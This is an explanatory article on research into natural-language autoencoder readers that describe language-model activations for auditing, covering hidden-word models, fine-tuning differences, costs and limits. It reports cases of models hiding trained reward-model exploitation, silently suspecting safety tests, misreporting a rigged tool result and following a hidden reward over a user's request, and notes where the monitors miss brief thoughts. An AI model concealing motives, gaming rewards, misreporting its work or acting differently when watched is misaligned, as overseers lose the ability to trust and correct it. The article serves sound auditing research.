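To check for text inversion, Torrielli and colleagues applied the released autoencoder readers, without further training, to models that hid the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the hidden word at 14% to 27% of positions. When the models were given identical prompts, the descriptions named the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at 2.8% at most. Since the text was the same for each model, the readers can't have recovered the word from the prompt.

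### Reading the difference between two models

If the auditor also has the model from before fine-tuning, subtracting its activation removes much of what the two models share:

Δ = h(suspect model) − h(original model)

Both activations come from the same token of the same prompt. An autoencoder's reader has never trained on differences between activations, so Blasi Núñez and colleagues first checked whether it could describe the result of adding and subtracting them. They used analogies such as king − man + woman, where the result should be close to "queen". When they took the activations at the words themselves, 80% to 87% of the descriptions named the right answer and almost none mentioned the subtracted word. The rate was still 77% to 82% for analogies where the reader never named the answer from the third word alone.

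They then applied the readers to 80 hidden-word models, 20 for each of four original models. The prompts were unrelated to the secret, such as a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. With four descriptions per difference, the hidden word appeared in the descriptions for most of the models. It appeared most often at tokens before the user's message, such as the chat markers and the system prompt. An auditor can therefore sometimes recover the word before the suspect model has written anything.

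At any one of these early tokens, however, the reader usually recovered a given word either almost always or almost never, so an auditor should read several tokens. The auditor should also compare the result with descriptions from other fine-tuned models. The reader had high recovery rates for "book" and "song", but it also mentioned them for many models that were hiding a different word. With Qwen2.5-7B, it mentioned "book" in 40% of cases where that was the wrong word.

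Further training on differences, with the reconstruction reward plus a bonus for naming the right word, improved the readers. On seven words held out of training, Qwen2.5-7B's reader named the right word in 35.8% of cases, up from 9.2%. It improved substantially on five of them ("blue", "cloud", "jump", "leaf" and "snow") but still rarely found "flag" or "flame". It also began to mention "snow" for several of the other models. Gemma-3-12B's reader improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

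Secret words are easy to score, but real fine-tuning changes broader behaviour. Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested readers on versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful advice. An auditing agent used each tool's output to work out what the training had changed, and received a grade from 1 to 5. The black-box agent had no access to activations but could send both models up to five prompts.

| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation Oracle | Autoencoder reader | Black-box agent |
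|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The autoencoder's reader may have scored lower because its descriptions usually open with the text's genre and format, such as a blog article, and mention the subject of the fine-tuning only in passing. The agent took the repeated genre labels to be the main finding. The ranking of the Activation Oracle and the Activation Difference Lens is uncertain, because Karvonen and colleagues had found them about equal on similar models, with average grades of about 2.

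### Reusing a reader on a fine-tuned model

Training a new reader for every version of a model would be expensive. To find out when an existing one still works, Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the activations:

shift = (squared distance between the two models' activations) / (variance of the original model's activations)

They first scaled all activations to the same length. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as the original model's activations typically lie from their mean.

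For Qwen2.5-7B, the existing reader and reconstructor worked slightly better on the hidden-word models than on the original, with the FVE rising by about 0.1. For the two Gemma models, the FVE rose slightly on neutral prompts and didn't change significantly on prompts about the secret. For Llama-3.3-70B, however, the median shift on prompts about the secret was 0.72, and the FVE fell by 0.24 to 0.39 but remained comparable to that of the original Qwen model.

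The shift takes little compute to measure, but it is an imprecise warning sign, since Gemma-3-27B had a shift of 0.52 and lost only 0.045. Heavy retraining is a clearer problem. The reader for Qwen2.5-7B was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a related model trained on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code.

### Finding a hidden motive

In a harder test, the auditor has to explain why a model behaves oddly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which score answers during training. Those researchers first trained it on made-up documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The resulting habits seem unrelated. For example, it adds chocolate to recipes and avoids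 telling users to see a doctor.

An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with different combinations of tools. It could talk to the model, read its activations with the autoencoder's reader or a sparse autoencoder, and search the training data. To win, its report had to establish that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports with a rubric that two researchers had tuned on 22 reports they graded by hand, adding credit for evidence from the model's internals, which an older rubric undervalued. Because the rubric and the auditor had both changed, the results aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

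Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with the reader and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. If investigations were independent, ten of them with the reader would have a 72% to 80% chance of producing at least one correct report, but the auditor would still have to recognise it among eight or nine wrong ones.

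The claim that the reader succeeded without the training data needs qualifying. The made-up documents weren't in the reader's training text, but the reader began as a copy of the suspect model, which had learned from them. When a description named the Oxford study, the information could have come from the reader's own weights instead of the activation. This makes little difference to an auditor who only wants to find the root cause, but it matters more for a claim about what the model was representing as it wrote a recipe. A reader built from the ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help distinguish the two sources.

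The choice of layer was also crucial. The successful reader used activations from a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Readers trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often produced text that mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which left the root cause unidentified. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

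The reader also raised the success rate when the agent could search all the training data. It didn't help when the agent could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the documents about the study. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setting.

The reader didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. It mainly helped them connect a habit to its cause. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the activations from the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias.

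### Suspicions that the model doesn't state

A model may behave better than usual if it suspects it is in a safety test, so auditors want to know when it suspects this. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In one transcript of this test, the model chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned being tested. But a description of its activations included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

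To measure this more broadly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found signs of it in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never stated a suspicion. Anthropic reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

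Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should change. Their first check was the comparison between evaluations and ordinary use. They also steered the model towards or away from a representation of being tested, and the measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. Finally, when they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some differences were within the noise.

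These results are consistent with the claim that the reader detects suspicion, but other explanations are possible. A reader that merely recognised test-like text would also respond less to realistic prompts. One description that the grader counted as aware, "Consistent with swebench task format", could be just a remark about the format. With steering, the reader could detect the added vector directly, whether or not the model's belief changed.

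Even if the measure tracks suspicion, its absolute level means little. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of descriptions, independently, and one flagged description is enough to flag a transcript. With 50 descriptions per transcript, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, of transcripts in which the model had no suspicion. At an error rate of 1%, it would flag 39%. Reading more tokens would raise both figures. A result of 20% therefore doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

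The measure can also underestimate awareness. On the blackmail test, it showed less awareness than the model stated openly, because the 50 randomly sampled tokens often missed the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion. Even descriptions of tokens next to that passage showed no awareness. The researchers therefore recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions. An auditor could also ask the model afterwards whether the transcript was a test, but the model might work that out only when asked, or answer dishonestly.

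### Testing the hypothesis

Other interpretability tools can sometimes confirm part of a reading. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a tool the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own answer. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where it misreported the result. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

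They checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91", which was active before the model used the tool, contributed more than a feature for "ends in 92" that came from the tool's result. This supports the claim about the precomputed answer, but it doesn't test the claim about intent.

The reconstructor makes another kind of test possible. The auditor edits one idea in a description z to produce z′, turns both versions into activations, and steers the model with the difference:

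Δ = ĥ(z′) − ĥ(z)

h ← h + s · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here ĥ is the reconstruction, h is the source model's activation, and s sets the strength. Taking the difference removes much of what the two versions share, including some of the reconstructor's errors.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method in the rabbit-to-mouse experiment, where it worked about half the time. Some of the other couplets were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, with a reader for the layer where earlier work had located the planning, the edit consistently produced "mouse". The partial success on Opus may therefore be due to the choice of layer, but the plan may also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too imprecise.

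The rhyme test has a further weakness, because adding a direction for "mouse" could make the model write "mouse" whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

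Since the edit changed only the description of the reward, this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is also a weak control. The study of silent arithmetic showed that an unrelated edit can work almost as often as the right one, so an auditor should also try some unrelated edits.

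The simplest test is often to change the prompt, as the researchers did with "vodka". An activation reader is a poor substitute. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), which Bazzani and Mossing cite, found that readers and other activation tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

### What an audit costs

For Gemma-3-27B, training the autoencoder with reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. This took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 GPUs each, or 576 GPU-hours, not counting the warm start. An auditor can skip this training by reusing a released reader on a lightly fine-tuned model.

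Reading activations also takes a lot of compute. The reader for Claude generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes 10,000 × 500 = 5 million tokens. The number of tokens varies widely between plans for reading the same transcript.

| Plan | Descriptions | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Every position, ten descriptions each | 100,000 | 50,000,000 |
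| Every position, one description each | 10,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Averages over windows of 16 positions | 625 | 312,500 |
| 5% of positions | 500 | 250,000 |
| 50 random positions | 50 | 25,000 |

The released readers for open models use fewer tokens, about 130 per description according to Torrielli and colleagues, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript takes about 1.3 million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of transcripts much longer than 10,000 tokens, which are common in real audits.

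A person or another model also has to read the descriptions. *nla verbalizations on auditbench llama 70b* describes an attempt to give them to an auditing agent investigating versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The agent couldn't take in every description, so it received a selection based on reconstruction error. This gives the agent less to read, but every description still has to be generated because its reconstruction error can't be computed without it.

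Random sampling takes little compute but is likely to miss brief events. If a thought shows up at only one token in 10,000, a random 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it, and a sample of 50 positions has a 0.5% chance. An auditor looking for such a thought should start with likely places, such as the beginning of the assistant's turn or the point where the odd behaviour occurs.
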